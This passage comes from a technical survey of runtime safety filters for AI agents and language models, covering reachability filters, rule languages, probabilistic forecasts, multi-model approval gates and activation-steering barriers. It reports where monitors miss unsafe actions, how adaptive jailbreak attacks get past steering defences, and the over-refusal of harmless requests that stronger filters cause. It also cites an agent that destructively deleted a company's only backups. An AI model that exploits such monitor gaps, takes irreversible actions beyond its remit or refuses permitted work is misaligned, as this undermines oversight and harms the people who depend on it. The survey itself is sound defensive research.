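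2. The simulator carries out the chosen action and returns the new margin. An action can consist of many tokens, but the world changes only when the action is complete, so only the last token receives the new margin. Training then adjusts the scores to fit the discounted Bellman equation.
3. To keep the model from producing gibberish, training considers only the likeliest tokens, those that together make up 90% of the original model's probability. Developers usually penalise a model for straying from its original scores instead. That would shift the safety values, and the filter needs their sign to tell safe from unsafe.
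4. At run time, the value of the agent's proposed action serves as the monitor, and the action with the highest value serves as the fallback. The filter replaces any proposal whose value is zero or less. In the cart, this rule would also replace the removal of the $20 item, even though a total of exactly $50 is allowed.

The filter reads only text and proposed actions, so it can protect different agents without access to their weights. Training took 66 hours for driving and 150 hours for shopping on a single consumer graphics card.

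When ReGuard has to write whole sentences, safety values alone do not keep the language coherent, so Pandya and colleagues add 38 times the safety value to the original model's score for each token. The factor is large because the original scores reach 20 or 30, while safety values are mostly below 1. A token whose safety value is 0.1 higher than another's gets 3.8 more points added to its score, which multiplies its odds relative to the other token by about 45. The researchers used this blend only in the test where ReGuard advised a driver.

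### Driving by text

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two round obstacles. Every half second, the model reads a description of distances and angles and chooses to steer left, right or straight on. The car has no brakes, so refusing to answer is not safe. Each policy in the table controlled the car alone for the whole course. A few runs neither reached the goal nor failed.

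| Policy | Reached the goal (%) | Crashed or left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true state | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Trained on single steps, labels from the true-state policy | 81.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained on single steps, labels from a language model | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4 | 70.2 |
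| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3 | 72.5 |

A small model that received only text came within eight points of a policy that knew the car's exact position. The five models at the bottom date from 2024 and 2025 and had no training for the task. Their scores show how much outcome training can add to a small model, but not how today's best models would drive.

ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. Pandya and colleagues compared the monitor's decision on each proposed action with what happened when the fallback took over afterwards. The monitor approved 99% of the actions from which the fallback kept the car safe. It rejected only 56% of those from which the fallback failed (the true negative rate) and approved the other 44%.

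The same monitor agreed almost perfectly with the true-state monitor about when an ideal driver could still escape, but it overestimated its own fallback, which is not an ideal driver. A safety filter's guarantee requires the fallback to succeed from every state that the monitor accepts, and ReGuard does not meet this condition. Raising the threshold above zero should catch more of the actions after which the fallback would fail, but it would also cause more interventions. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, though they suggest that conformal prediction could provide one after training.

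### Why a one-step monitor is too late

Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard with three open models of increasing size and compared it with a classifier in the style of Llama Guard, which they had trained on 200,000 driving examples to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three models. The classifier gave the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever the classifier raised an alarm. No more cars reached the goal with the classifier than with the unprotected models.

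Adding a recovery policy hardly helped because the policy got control too late. One of the policies tested could steer well enough to reach the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone.

In the test, the car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres and each obstacle has a radius of 10 metres. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle must start turning at least 8.4 metres before the edge, since √(22² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4. The car travels 5 metres between decisions, so a monitor that looks ahead must reject "straight on" once the gap is below 13.4 metres. A one-step monitor would not reject it until the gap is below 5 metres, when no steering can prevent the crash.

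The cart has the same problem. No first removal completes an order, so a one-step monitor would approve removing the $10 item. It would raise the alarm only at the second removal, when every choice results in an order above $50.

### Shopping and giving advice

The carts in the simulated shop held up to ten items, and the model read each page as 500 to 900 tokens of text. ReGuard was tested on only eight starting carts and kept the order within budget for seven of them (87.5%). GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. The model that ReGuard started from and an 8-billion-parameter Llama each succeeded with five, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama succeeded with four.

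A gain of two carts over the starting model is weak evidence. A short program that removed the most expensive items would also get the best possible result on every cart. The test shows that a model can learn from outcomes through the text of a web page, but it would take a harder task to show that a shopping agent benefits from such a filter.

In the third setting, ReGuard advised a driver played by Llama-3.1-8B, which then chose how to steer. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise did something else. ReGuard's prompt already contained the right steering choice, taken from the true-state policy, so the test measured how well ReGuard could get the driver to comply. The F1 column compares the successful runs with those of the true-state policy, where 1 is a perfect match.

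| Driver | Source of advice | Reached the goal (%) | Failed (%) | F1 | Steps with advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | none | 44.9 | 54.7 | 0.68 | 0 |
| | ReGuard, only when its monitor raised an alarm | 64.2 | 25.4 | 0.84 | 62.1 |
| | untrained 1B model | 82.4 | 16.6 | 0.97 | 100 |
| | ReGuard | 84.9 | 15.1 | 0.99 | 100 |
| Heeds only urgent advice | none | 26.4 | 67.8 | 0.47 | 0 |
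| | ReGuard, only when its monitor raised an alarm | 41.6 | 57.1 | 0.65 | 72.4 |
| | untrained 1B model | 42.9 | 56.7 | 0.66 | 100 |
| | ReGuard | 53.3 | 46.5 | 0.76 | 100 |

The cooperative driver benefited mostly from hearing the right answer at every step, and training added only 2.5 points. Training added about 10 points for the stubborn driver because ReGuard had learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. The margin function measures only distances, so training does not discourage exaggeration. A human driver might soon stop listening to an assistant that constantly exaggerates the danger.

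With both drivers, advice at every step worked better than advice only after an alarm. This fits the driving result, where the monitor let many doomed actions through.

### Rules that run before an action

ReGuard needs a simulator and days of training. A simpler design lets people write rules for when to intervene. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for these rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. For example, a rule for a banking agent can run before every transfer, check whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider.

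The conditions in AgentSpec's rules are ordinary program functions that return true or false, and checking them takes milliseconds. AgentSpec hooks into LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and can run rules before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent declares the task finished.

In a test with 750 risky requests to a coding agent, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The reported detection rate of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the relevant flaw. Without those two, the rate is 91%. The rules caught every attempt to post sensitive files online but only 3 of 25 programs in a category about side channels, which leak secrets indirectly, for instance through timing. Wang, Poskitt and Sun inspected the 333 flagged programs themselves, judged 58 harmless and let them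 run.

The rules stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the dangerous tasks in the tests. Without them, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. The rules slightly lowered its success rate on safe tasks, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, they prevented every violation. These results are less general than they look, because people wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. They show that the software reliably enforces a rule once someone has written it.

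Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. For the household robot, 96% of the actions that o1's rules flagged were risky, but the rules missed 29% of the risky actions. In the driving test, the rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

A rule accounts for the agent's later steps only if the rule's author planned for them. The rule "Before checkout, stop if the total is above $50" blocks a bad order but doesn't help the agent produce a good one. The rule "Before a removal, stop unless the item is the most expensive in the cart" does help, but only because its author had already worked out which item the agent should remove.

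### Forecasts from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, uses logs of earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule later in its current run. An expert describes the state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and marks the unsafe combinations. The software then counts how often one combination followed another in the logs. In one example, a robot turned the stove on next in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of 17%.

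The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. To avoid treating rare events as impossible, the software adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. The probability of staying safe from state *s* then satisfies

*P*safe(*s*) = sum over next states *s*′ of *P*(*s*′ | *s*) · *P*safe(*s*′)

with *P*safe = 0 in every unsafe state. If the value falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes.

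Suppose a robot is in a kitchen with the stove on. It turns the stove off in 80% of cases and leaves the kitchen with the stove still on in the other 20%. Once outside, it stays away too long in 30% of cases and otherwise returns in time to turn the stove off. The probability of staying safe is therefore 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94 while the robot is in the kitchen and 0.70 once it leaves. With an alarm threshold of θ = 0.9, the alarm sounds as the robot leaves, before the stove has been unattended for too long.

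The Markov chain predicts what this particular agent will probably do, whereas the safety value function gives the result of the best possible behaviour from now on. The chain can therefore reveal a tendency towards unsafe behaviour while a safe course of action is still available, but the operator has to collect new runs whenever the agent's underlying model changes.

Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. After an alarm, ProbGuard either halted the robot or sent it a warning and let it plan again.

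| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe runs (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warn and plan again | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also nearly all useful work. A warning at the same threshold preserved most of the completed tasks. The fairest comparison for the warning is halting at θ = 0.3, which completed about as many tasks but left twice as many unsafe runs.

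A second test used Apollo, a conventional self-driving system with no language model. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms and warned of every violation, up to 15.8 seconds ahead. But in three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.7 seconds of notice, but they also flagged 75% of safe drives at θ = 0.5 and all of them at θ = 0.7, where a warning no longer distinguished safe drives from unsafe ones.

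The ProbGuard team learned each Markov chain from only 30 runs. By its analysis, it would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the household forecasts are within 10 percentage points of the truth. That guarantee would still depend on the choice of facts, as Baheri and Wei's does. For example, if the robot behaves differently after an interruption and no fact records interruptions, more data won't correct the forecast.

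### Telling the agent what went wrong

In the household test, ProbGuard's warning added the rule at risk, the current state and the predicted transition with its probability to the agent's prompt. The agent then chose what to do next. AgentSpec's option to have the model reconsider works similarly. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reports that guardrail research is converging on such designs and that they outperform filters that only allow or block, but it cites only one system, TRIAD, for this. The ProbGuard test, which compared warnings with halting, supports the claim about performance for one agent in one set of tasks.

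Feedback lets the agent use what it knows about the task. In the cart example, the filter's fallback would always remove the $30 item first. If the agent instead learns that removing the $10 item makes the budget unreachable, it can choose whether to remove the $30, $25 or $20 item based on what the user wants most.

However, a warning does not force the agent to act safely. The household agent still ended 14% of its runs unsafely, and each new proposal an agent is allowed to make is another chance for the monitor to miss an unsafe action. A sensible combination would be to explain the first rejection to the agent and impose the fallback if its next proposal also fails the check. The filter has to leave enough time for the second attempt, which is easier in a shop than in a moving car.

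### Approval gates for servers and factories

Some actions are too consequential to leave to a quick automatic check. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space on a database server. It finds a folder called "active", assumes from the name that it holds backups in progress, and deletes the contents. These were the only backups from which the company could restore its data. Access controls and syntax checks would have allowed the deletion, because the agent had permission to delete files and the command was syntactically correct.

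The gate requires the agent to submit each change as a structured proposal. The proposal lists the resources affected, the operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and comes with a signed record of the agent's observations, tool results and reasons. Several language models then review it in roles such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read selected data about the system but can't change anything. Changes that affect more systems, need higher privileges or are harder to undo require stronger agreement, and certain roles have a veto. A separate program checks the signed votes and carries out the change.

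The reviewers must come from different model families because similar models make similar mistakes. In He and Yu's tests, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes. Requiring approval from three such reviewers would lower this to about 0.6% (0.185³) if they erred independently, but would leave it at 18.5% if they always made the same mistakes. A hostile instruction hidden in the proposal could also mislead several reviewers at once, since they all read the same text.

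He and Yu tested the gate on 500 scenarios involving databases, access rights and Kubernetes, a system for managing software on many servers. The gate cut unsafe approvals from 18.5% to 0.3%, but these figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, which reviewers would find hardest to decide. It added a median delay of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the level of risk, which is tolerable for most infrastructure changes. He and Yu developed the gate themselves, so this was not an independent test.

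A related problem in industrial plants is that advice based on a correct diagnosis can still be dangerous. A model may correctly identify a reactor's loss of cooling but recommend a step that relies on a faulty flow sensor or exceeds the model's authority. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents an offline test for such advice. The test covers two simulated plants, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and could inform the design of a live gate.

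The model under test has to submit its advice as a record that includes the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, its level of authority and a way to reverse the action. At the lowest level of authority it may only advise. At the next it may propose limited corrections for human approval, and at the highest it may propose actions within fixed operating limits. The record then goes through five checks:

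- whether it is complete and well formed
- whether the evidence is valid
- whether the model has understood the hazard
- whether procedure and authority permit the action
- whether a simulation predicts acceptable consequences

Failing any check disqualifies the advice, however good it is otherwise. With a weighted average, an excellent diagnosis could offset a forbidden action. The model also can't set how far ahead the simulation runs, so it can't keep a delayed accident out of the results by choosing a short simulation.

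Misra and colleagues count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. An advisory system uses these answers as its fallback actions. Whether holding is safe depends on the plant. For example, a reactor that is losing its cooling continues to heat up while the operator waits.

### Obstacles to wider use

ReGuard learned to drive by crashing repeatedly in a simulator. Shop prices are also easy to simulate, but no reliable simulator can predict how a client will react to an email or how much harm a leaked document will do. A language model's judgement is a poor substitute, at least in the driving test. The policy trained on single steps reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when its labels came from the true-state policy, but in only 44.4% when a language model judged the actions. Logs can help, as ProbGuard shows, but they contain few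 disasters, and operators can't cause more for training data.

No fallback policy can recover from an irreversible action, such as a wrong payment or a deleted backup, so safety depends entirely on the check before the action. Engineers can enlarge the safe set by making actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a recycle bin or delaying outgoing emails by a few minutes. In the company system that Telukunta and colleagues describe, all tool calls go through a gateway that can undo an action with a compensating one. This works for a configuration change, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a password to a stranger.

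ReGuard's constraint is also fixed during training. If the user lowers the budget from $50 to $40, the five-item cart's best margin changes from +$5 to −$5. A program that does the arithmetic can calculate the new margin immediately, but a network trained for $50 may need retraining. A rule in AgentSpec needs only a new number, but it doesn't calculate what the agent can still achieve. For narrow tasks, engineers can combine an adjustable limit with that calculation by writing a small explicit model of the cart and searching it before each click. A general office assistant has too many tools and possible harms for this approach, and its users may change their minds about what is acceptable during a task.

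## Steering a language model's internal activations

ReGuard and AgentSpec check an action after the agent has proposed it. The model's operator can also intervene earlier, by changing the model's activations while it computes the next word. Several groups use control theory to choose the size and direction of these changes. Most of their tests involve chatbots that users try to trick into giving harmful answers.

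### An answer as a path of activations

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers. At every layer, the latest position in the text has an activation, a list of numbers that summarises the text up to that point. The list has 1,536 entries in Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. At any one layer, each new token adds a new list, so an answer of 200 tokens traces a path of 200 points through a space with one dimension for each entry.

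A classifier can often identify harmful answers from the model's internal activations. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, trained such classifiers on three models, with average accuracies between 84% and 97%. If the classifier's output is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones, it has the form of a barrier function *h*(*z*), where *z* is the activation. The gradient of *h* gives the direction in which a small change to *z* would increase *h* fastest. A guardrail that checks finished text can reject an answer but doesn't provide this direction.

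The comparison with a robot is imperfect because a robot's next position follows from its current position and command, whereas a language model computes each activation from all the text so far. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, point out that the exact state is the model's stored record of every earlier token, which grows with the answer. They use the latest token's activation as a fixed-size stand-in.

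### How BarrierSteer works

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, build a filter called BarrierSteer from classifiers of this kind.

1. They take 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and disguise them with nine attack methods, such as role-play prompts written by people or strings found by an optimisation program. A separate classifier labels each of the model's answers as safe or unsafe, and every activation at layer 20 inherits the label of its answer. This gives about 2.75 million labelled activations per model.
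2. Four small neural networks learn to turn an activation into a number. Training pushes all four numbers to zero or above for safe activations, and at least one of them below zero for unsafe activations.
3. While the model writes, the filter evaluates the four barriers at every token. If none is negative, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise the filter corrects it, and the remaining layers compute the next token from the corrected version.

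If an answer ends in instructions for a bomb, even its harmless-looking first words are labelled unsafe. The barriers can therefore learn to recognise early that an answer is heading for harm, which the one-step classifiers in the driving tests could not do. However, the labels are noisy, because the same opening words can also begin a harmless answer.

To calculate the correction, Tran and colleagues assume very simple dynamics:

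*z*′ = *u*

The activation changes at exactly the rate *u* that the filter commands. The nominal command *u*ₙ is the step the model has just taken, *z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁. The filter looks for the nearest step that satisfies the barrier condition, ∇*h* · *u* ≥ −α*h*, with *h* and its gradient evaluated at *z*ₜ. With a single barrier, this quadratic program has a closed-form solution, so the filter needs no solver:

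*u* = *u*ₙ + max{ 0, −(∇*h* · *u*ₙ + α*h*) / ‖∇*h*‖² } ∇*h*

The filter then replaces *z*ₜ with *z*ₜ₋₁ + *u*.

### The correction in small numbers

Suppose an activation has two entries and the barrier is *h* = 4 − *z*₁ − *z*₂, so its gradient is (−1, −1). The previous activation was (1, 2), where *h* = 1. The model now produces (2, 4), where *h* = −2, so the filter intervenes.

The model's own step was (1, 2). With α = 0.1, the condition requires the two entries of the step to add up to −0.2 or less, but they add up to 3. The filter removes the excess of 3.2 by subtracting 1.6 from each entry, which gives the step (−0.6, 0.4) and the corrected activation (0.4, 2.4), where *h* = 1.2. The second entry of the step is still larger than the first by 1, because the filter changes only the part of the step that crosses the boundary.

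For a flat boundary like this one, the corrected activation has the value *h*(*z*ₜ₋₁) − α*h*(*z*ₜ), which here is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Even a tiny α therefore cancels all movement towards the boundary, and a larger α pushes the activation further from it. If the previous activation was already unsafe, the corrected one may be too. For example, if *h*(*z*ₜ₋₁) were −1 instead of 1, the corrected value would be −0.8.

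BarrierSteer changes an activation only after it has crossed the boundary, so it does not limit how fast the activation approaches. A robot's barrier filter applies the condition at every step, which slows the robot well before it reaches the wall.

### Merging several barriers

With several barriers, the filter would need a solver again. Tran and colleagues avoid this by merging the barriers into one smooth function:

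*B*(*z*) = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κ*h*₁(*z*)) + e^(−κ*h*₂(*z*)) + … )

*B* is never higher than the lowest barrier, so keeping *B* at or above zero keeps every barrier at or above zero. A larger constant κ brings *B* closer to the lowest barrier. If two barriers have values 0.5 and −0.2, *B* is about −0.20 with κ = 10 and about −0.60 with κ = 1.

This makes the filter fast. On Qwen2-1.5B, a correction with the merged barrier takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 33.8 milliseconds for solving the full quadratic program. Writing a set of test answers took 39.4 seconds with the filter and 35.3 seconds without it.

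### Resistance to attack

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on 80 requests that were not in its training data, disguised with the same nine attack methods. They also ran an adaptive attack, which searches for a successful prompt while the defence is active. The main comparison is SaP, the earlier filter by Chen and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentages with no defence, with SaP and with BarrierSteer, in that order.

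| | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, nine methods | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 |
| Successful adaptive attacks | 70.0 / 67.3 / 53.0 | 74.0 / 70.0 / 19.6 | 72.0 / 76.0 / 1.6 | 62.0 / 63.3 / 24.8 |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 28.0 / 33.3 / 32.0 | 20.4 / 15.6 / 21.0 | 41.6 / 38.7 / 43.4 | 27.6 / 29.5 / 29.4 |
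| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.9 / 71.9 / 71.9 | 64.7 / 64.5 / 63.1 | 46.5 / 46.6 / 46.6 | 55.7 / 55.7 / 55.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.2 / 73.7 / 73.7 | 64.2 / 64.7 / 62.6 | 20.9 / 20.9 / 20.9 | 24.9 / 12.6 / 13.0 |

BarrierSteer stops nearly all attacks of the kinds it was trained on, cutting their average success rate on Ministral-8B from 51.19% to 0.83%. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, still succeed 19.6% of the time on that model and 53% on Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma figure is from the best of seven settings and has a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. At the other six settings, adaptive attacks succeeded 64% to 73% of the time, about as often as with no defence (70%). There is therefore little evidence that BarrierSteer stops adaptive attacks on Gemma.

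With the filter, Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score falls by about half, from 24.94% to 12.95%, which contradicts Tran and colleagues' conclusion that the filter preserves the models' abilities. The drop is no smaller when the correction is a tenth as strong, and it also occurs with SaP and two simpler steering methods. This suggests a shared cause, perhaps in the software that edits the activations, but the paper doesn't explain the drop.

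BarrierSteer's defence comes from how it corrects unsafe activations as well as from detecting them. An older method, activation addition, subtracts the average unsafe activation from the average safe one and adds the resulting vector to every activation. This is open-loop control, because the correction doesn't depend on any measurement. When Tran and colleagues used BarrierSteer's barriers to determine when to add this fixed vector on Gemma, 18.2% of attacks still succeeded. When they calculated the correction from the current activation instead, none did.

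### The price of a stronger correction

The constant α determines how hard the filter pushes. These are the percentages for Ministral-8B, averaged over several training runs.

| α | Successful attacks | Successful adaptive attacks | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18.2 | 74.4 | 15.8 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| 0.01 | 8.6 | 61.3 | 15.5 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
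| 0.2 | 0.3 | 11.3 | 68.3 | 55.8 | 10.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 57.9 | 43.9 | 5.8 |

When α rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the model comes to refuse two thirds of the harmless requests and loses most of its ability to do mathematics. The best setting is right next to this drop in performance and varies by model. On Qwen2-1.5B, refusals of harmless requests already rise from 29% to 60% between α = 0.01 and α = 0.1. An operator would have to test each model to find the right value.

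Tran and colleagues write that their main results use α = 0.01, but the figures for Ministral, Gemma and Llama match those from their runs at α = 0.1. The discrepancy matters most for Ministral, where α = 0.01 would let through 8.6% of ordinary attacks and 61.3% of adaptive ones.

The strength also affects how to interpret Tran and colleagues' test of merged barriers. They trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud and sexual content, and used them on Qwen2-1.5B. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of requests. A single barrier lowered this to 4.7% on average, and merging all 14 lowered it to 0.86%.

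But they ran this test at α = 1, a strength at which the same model refused 77% of harmless requests in the main experiment. They also set κ to 0.01. With 14 barriers, this puts the merged value *B* at least 264 (ln 14 divided by 0.01) below the average of the individual values, which makes the push much stronger unless the barriers have values in the hundreds. With κ = 50, where *B* is close to the lowest barrier, 7.6% of the answers were harmful, more than with an average single barrier. Solving the full program with all 14 constraints gave 1.8%, so combining barriers seems to help. But the results for this test cover only the share of harmful answers, which would be zero for a model that refused everything.

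### SaP and the shape of the boundary

SaP, short for Safety Polytope, uses flat boundaries. It first converts the activation into a longer list of features, most of them zero. As *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) summarises the method, a text is safe if its features **f** satisfy every one of *K* linear constraints:

φₖ · **f** ≤ ξₖ

The weights φₖ and thresholds ξₖ are learned in training. The constraints together enclose a region with flat faces. If the features fall outside this region, SaP searches for the smallest change to the activation that brings them back in. On Qwen2-1.5B, this search takes 191 milliseconds per token in Tran and colleagues' setup, about 80 times as long as BarrierSteer's formula takes.

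Some of the faces correspond to recognisable kinds of harm, though the training labels were only "safe" or "unsafe". One face reacted mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. An engineer can therefore see which constraint an answer violated. This is harder with BarrierSteer's neural barriers.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, SaP reduced the success rate of attacks on Ministral-8B from 55.8% to 3.3%. When Tran and colleagues reran the test using only requests that were absent from training, 23.9% of attacks still succeeded. The difference suggests that part of SaP's original success came from requests it had seen in training. Tran and colleagues developed a competing method, but their stricter test better measures how the filter would handle new requests.

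The two groups also disagree about flat boundaries. Chen and colleagues replaced the flat constraints with an ordinary neural classifier. It identified unsafe text slightly more accurately on all three models, but steering with it stopped fewer attacks. In Tran and colleagues' merging test, 0.86% of answers were harmful with neural barriers and 2.89% with flat ones. The groups used different methods to train their networks and correct the activations, so neither result settles which kind of boundary is better. A classifier can correctly identify which side of the boundary an activation is on and still have a slope that points in an unhelpful direction. The latent filters for robots had a similar problem until their developers smoothed the margin function.

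SaP also made Ministral-8B write incoherent text under many attacks. In all these tests, a garbled answer counts as a blocked attack, so a low rate of successful attacks doesn't mean that the user received a sensible refusal.

### Forecasting where a sentence will end

Karnik and Bansal apply reachability to text. They use a classifier trained on tweets to estimate the probability that the text so far is offensive, and define the margin as 0.5 minus that probability. Their method, BRT-Align, learns a function *V*(*z*) that predicts the smallest margin in the rest of the answer. Training uses the discounted Bellman equation from the robot filters but leaves out the maximum over actions, so *V* predicts the smallest margin if nobody intervenes. A negative value therefore means that the answer is predicted to become offensive, even if a correction could still prevent it.

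On average, the forecast flags an offensive answer 7 to 10 tokens before it is complete. For Llama 2 7B, it flagged 98% of the offensive answers and 25% of the inoffensive ones. That model wrote offensive text for at most 14% of the prompts in any of the three test sets, and at that rate about 60% of the alarms would be false. That many false alarms would be a serious drawback if each one ended the conversation, but they matter less if an alarm only triggers a small correction.

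When *V* falls below a threshold, BRT-Align tries small random changes to the activation and keeps the one with the highest *V*. Karnik and Bansal compared it with SaP and with RE-Control, an earlier feedback method. RE-Control also learns a value function on activations and moves each activation in the direction that raises the value, but it is designed to increase a reward, not to enforce a boundary. The table shows the percentage of the unsteered model's offensive answers that each method made inoffensive.

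| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7 | 33.4 | 84.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0 | 48.4 | 73.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6 | 38.0 | 69.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9 | 16.9 | 54.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3 | 40.4 | 67.4 |

The same classifier supplied the training signal and scored the results, so the test shows that BRT-Align lowers that classifier's score, not that it makes the text safe. For example, polite instructions for making a weapon would pass the classifier. The steered text also became less relevant to the prompt. In one published example, Llama 2 avoids a disturbing continuation by asking how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

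### Barriers outside the activations

CBF-LLM, by Miyaoka and Inoue, applies the barrier to a classifier's score for the text and restricts the probabilities of the next token accordingly, without changing the activations. Such a filter can work without access to the model's inner layers, but Tran and colleagues note that it has to solve an optimisation problem during generation, which can slow the process considerably.

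Hu, Robey and Liu apply barriers to whole dialogues, treating each turn as one step. This matters when an attacker splits a forbidden request into several harmless-looking questions.

### Keeping a set distance from the boundary

A barrier function lets a system come arbitrarily close to the edge of its safe set, so a small error in a learned boundary is enough to make the text unsafe. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a filter that also enforces a minimum distance from the edge.

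They build on a 2025 model by Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada that treats depth in the network as time, so the activations of all tokens change as they pass through the layers. A classifier scores the last token for toxicity, and *h* is the allowed toxicity minus this score. The controller can push only the first token, which influences the last one through attention. The push therefore can't change *h*′ immediately, only the rate at which *h*′ changes. The robot that takes acceleration commands has the same difficulty with its distance from a wall.

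To enforce a minimum distance ε, Singh and colleagues use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as *h* approaches ε:

*V*(*h*) = ln( *h* / (*h* − ε) )

With ε = 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.41 at *h* = 0.3 to 2.4 at *h* = 0.11. The filter makes the penalty shrink whenever *h* is below a target of 0.3. As a result, *h* provably never falls below 0.3, or below its starting value if that was lower.

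The simulation used a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the plain barrier filter. The new filter needed about 56 times as much control effort. In 1.3% of the runs, *h* still fell below 0.1. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the controller acts continuously, and the simulation worked in steps. When an adversary disturbed the control signal slightly, the text crossed the toxicity boundary in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the plain one. At twice the disturbance, the figures were 65% and 78%.

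The comparison favours the new filter because the plain one had no margin. An engineer could add one by subtracting 0.1 or 0.3 from *h*, just as raising the robot's distance limit allows for sensor error. The simulation doesn't show whether the new penalty works better than this simpler change. Singh and colleagues say they make no claims about deployed language models.

### What BarrierSteer's guarantee covers

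Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition for the merged function *B*. If the activation follows *z*′ = *u*, it stays inside the learned region once there, and moves closer if it starts outside. With α = 0.1, the violation has to shrink by about 10% per token, so it would take seven tokens to halve, and the model may have written a harmful sentence by then.

The assumption *z*′ = *u* holds for the edit itself, because the filter can set the activation to any value. It doesn't describe the next activation, which the model computes from the whole text and which may again be far outside the region. The theorem therefore covers one correction at a time, and the method relies on repeated checks, without a proof, to correct later activations. Even for one step, a curved barrier can have a different slope at *z*ₜ than at the corrected activation. Tran and colleagues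 acknowledge that a corrected activation can still be outside the region.

The safe region is also learned, so it only approximates what people consider harmful. It may include kinds of harm that were missing from the training data, and the layers after the correction can turn an activation that looks safe into unsafe text. The adaptive attacks show that these limits matter, since they succeeded even though every correction satisfied its formula.

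An agent can cause harm through its actions as well as its text. The agent that deleted the backups in the "active" folder would have issued the same command if the folder had held temporary files. If nothing it had read revealed the difference, its activations would also have been the same, and no barrier on them could have distinguished the safe deletion from the disastrous one. Such a barrier might catch an agent about to follow a malicious instruction if the training data contained similar cases, but a check on the resources that a command affects is still necessary.

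### Agents and frontier models

None of these four groups tested steering on an agent with tools or on a frontier model. Their experiments used chat answers and text completions from open models, the largest being OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer is not ready for production. They cite evidence that classifiers on activations can detect harmful output in frontier systems, but detecting it is easier than changing the activations without damaging the answer.

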